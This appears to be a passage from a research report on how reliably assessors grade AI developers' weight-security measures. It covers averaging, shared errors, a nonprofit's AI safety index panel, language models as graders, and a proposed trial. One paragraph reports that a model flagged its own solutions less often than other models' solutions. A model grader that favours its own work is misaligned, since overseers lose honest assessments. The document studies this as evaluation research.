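A majority vote catches fewer gaps than two assessors with a good adjudicator, because two people who missed a gap can outvote the one who found it. Failing the developer whenever either assessor reports a gap avoids this, but would produce about four false gaps over 100 measures. The adjudicator should therefore examine the disputed evidence, since one who only grades the measure again, with the same error rates as the assessors, does no better than a majority vote.

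Averaging is more useful for numerical scores, such as the percentage of measures met. Let r be the reliability of one assessor's score, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between developers. The rest, 1 − r, is error. Averaging the scores of k assessors divides the error by k, so the reliability of the average is r / (r + (1 − r)/k). This simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

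reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.4, three assessors have a combined reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. Two reach 0.57, five reach 0.77 and ten reach 0.87, so each additional assessor adds less than the one before. The formula can also be used to compare adding assessors with training them. Two Dutch inspectors who had not attended the meeting would together reach 0.64 on professionalism and 0.52 on pressure ulcers, while one inspector who had attended reached 0.59 and 0.54. If the whole gain came from the meeting, that one session raised reliability about as much as adding a second inspector to every visit would have.

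The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that assessors are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. Assessors who trained together may easily share errors. For example, they might all trust patch management tools that miss many machines at some developers. If 40 percent of the variation in one assessor's scores comes from real differences in security, 30 percent from this shared mistake and 30 percent from individual error, any two assessors' scores will correlate at 0.7. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.88 for the average of three assessors' scores. But only half of the variation in that average would reflect real differences in security, and even an unlimited number of assessors would raise that share only to 57 percent.

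Discussion before grading can also make assessors seem more reliable than they are. Assessors A and B agreed on 32 of 40 measures. If they had talked first and B had deferred to A on half of their eight disagreements, their agreement would have risen from 80 to 90 percent without either learning anything about the developer. Tuijn and colleagues expect reliability to rise further when inspectors visit in pairs, because they will discuss what they see. Their judgments would probably match more often, but nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from deference. Assessors should record their grades before they talk, as the teams in the Pentagon's joint assessments could have done, and keep those original grades after settling on a final one.

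### How one panel grades AI developers

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Reviewers graded only domains suited to their expertise and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. They also received a summary of relevant laws and codes, with the caution that it was not an official rubric. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

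The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. An average of 2.0, which is a C, could mean that everyone gave a C or that half the reviewers gave an A and half an F. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, a gap smaller than the step from C to C+, and readers cannot tell whether another panel would have reversed their order. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so the low grades for existential safety may be partly due to stricter reviewers in that domain. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade for each company without naming the reviewers.

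The panel's grades provide little information about how well companies protect model weights from theft. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess spending on weight protection, because companies rarely disclose it.

### Could a language model be the second assessor?

A language model can read the same file many times at little cost, so it is an attractive second assessor. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of university exams, distinguishes a model's consistency (whether it repeats its own grades in a new session) from its agreement with human experts. A model that marked every measure "met" would be perfectly consistent, but its judgments would be useless. Ten runs of one model are a poor substitute for ten assessors, because the model may make the same mistake every time, and averaging the runs would not remove it.

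The most detailed comparison with experts concerns the European Union's AI Act. For *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six people with legal training attended a session on the Act and then rated 120 excerpts from invented technical documents, with three people scoring each excerpt from 1 to 5 for compliance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, so considerable disagreement remained after the session. One excerpt about credit scoring, for example, received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two people with opposite biases, and alpha rose to 0.786 without them.

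Ten language models then did the same task. Their weighted kappa with the experts' median score ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's kappa does not show that it agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other, because the median of three scores is steadier than one person's score. o3 mini was lenient, scoring above the experts' median on 54.2 percent of the excerpts and below it on only 1.7 percent. Another model, GPT-4o, became less lenient when Marino and colleagues told it to be harsh, but its other results got worse.

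Results on security controls are mixed. In *ReCon* (2026), eight models judged policy evidence against the 93 controls of ISO/IEC 27002, the companion guide to ISO/IEC 27001. Kappa ranged from 0.038 to 0.528. The benchmark is for settings with limited computing resources, so stronger models might do better. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026) tested models on two organizations' policies and 1,007 controls from NIST SP 800-53. Experts generally agreed with the gaps the models found, but partial coverage was hard to judge. A "partly met" rating would probably be hard to judge in a security assessment too.

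Switching models can change the grades as much as switching human assessors. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models used the same instructions to check 300 solutions to science problems for invalid shortcuts. GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged about 26 percent. GPT-5.2 also flagged its own solutions less often than other models' solutions (35.3 percent versus 41.9 percent). Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in the solutions, because the other two models also flagged GPT-5.2's work at a below-average rate.

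A model may also have trouble assessing documents that another model wrote, and AI developers are likely to use models to draft their security policies. *BenGER* (2026) compared a model's grades with an expert's on answers to German legal problems. The model passed a test of whether it could stand in for another reviewer when people had written the answers, but failed it when language models had.

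Confidentiality makes the choice of model harder. A weight-security assessor can hardly send a developer's network diagrams to a competitor's model. The developer could run its own model on an isolated machine, but then the developer's product would be used to grade the developer's own defenses. A smaller open model avoids both problems, though the results in *ReCon* suggest it might be a poor judge. For now, a model seems more useful for pointing out evidence that a human assessor overlooked than for awarding grades.

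### A trial on RAND's text

Researchers could test these remedies on RAND's measures without auditing any developer twice. They could recruit 48 experienced security assessors and randomly assign them to four groups of 12, which would use either RAND's original wording or a rubric, with or without calibration.

All the assessors would grade the same six files, each describing one developer. A file would contain policies, access lists, system logs and interviews with staff, with sensitive details removed. It would cover 20 SL3 measures, of which about a dozen should be vague, such as frequent compromise assessment, and the rest precise, such as the limit of 20 people who may copy the weights. Researchers would plant gaps in the files, many close to the boundary between "met" and "not met", so they could count missed gaps as well as disagreements. The interviews could be on video, as in *The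 reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, where four psychiatrists independently rated the same claimant, one as the interviewer and three from the recording.

Every assessor would first grade two files with RAND's original wording, to establish how strict they were at the start. Half would then attend calibration sessions while the others practiced alone for the same length of time, since practice by itself might improve their grading. All would then grade the remaining four files alone, using the wording assigned to their condition.

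Researchers should split the calibrated assessors across several sessions. With three sessions of four people for each wording, they could compare agreement within sessions to agreement between them. If agreement were high within sessions but low between them, each group would have settled on its own reading of RAND's text.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Rubric against original wording, both without calibration | The effect of the wording |
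| Calibration against practice alone, both with the original wording | The effect of discussion and rulings |
| Gain from calibration with the rubric against gain with the original wording | Whether a rubric works better when assessors train on it |
| An assessor's strictness on vague measures against precise ones | Strict reading of vague words, as opposed to general strictness |
| The same assessor's grades on one file, several weeks apart | Inconsistency within one person |

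Each assessor would need about 24 hours, at ten minutes per grade plus four hours of calibration or practice. At $150 an hour, fees for all 48 assessors would come to about $173,000, roughly one and a half times the Pentagon's highest estimate for a single CMMC assessment. Writing the files and regrading some of them would cost extra. With twelve people per condition, the study could detect a large effect but might well miss a gain as small as the 0.09 that Tuijn and colleagues found for training, so finding no clear gain would not prove that calibration is useless.

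The main obstacle is getting real evidence, because few developers would let 48 outsiders read records of how they protect their weights, even after redaction. Removing network diagrams and alarm settings might also leave too little information to judge whether two layers are independent. Researchers could instead write files for invented developers and plant whatever gaps they wanted, but invented files are usually tidier than real ones. As in the earlier experiments, giving everyone identical files would probably make agreement higher than in real assessments.

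A single developer could allow a smaller test on its own premises. Six assessors with permission to see all the evidence could grade it, while six others grade a redacted copy. Comparing the two sets of grades would show how much redaction changes them. The developer could publish the agreement figures and keep the evidence secret, but readers would have to trust that it had not chosen its easiest measures.
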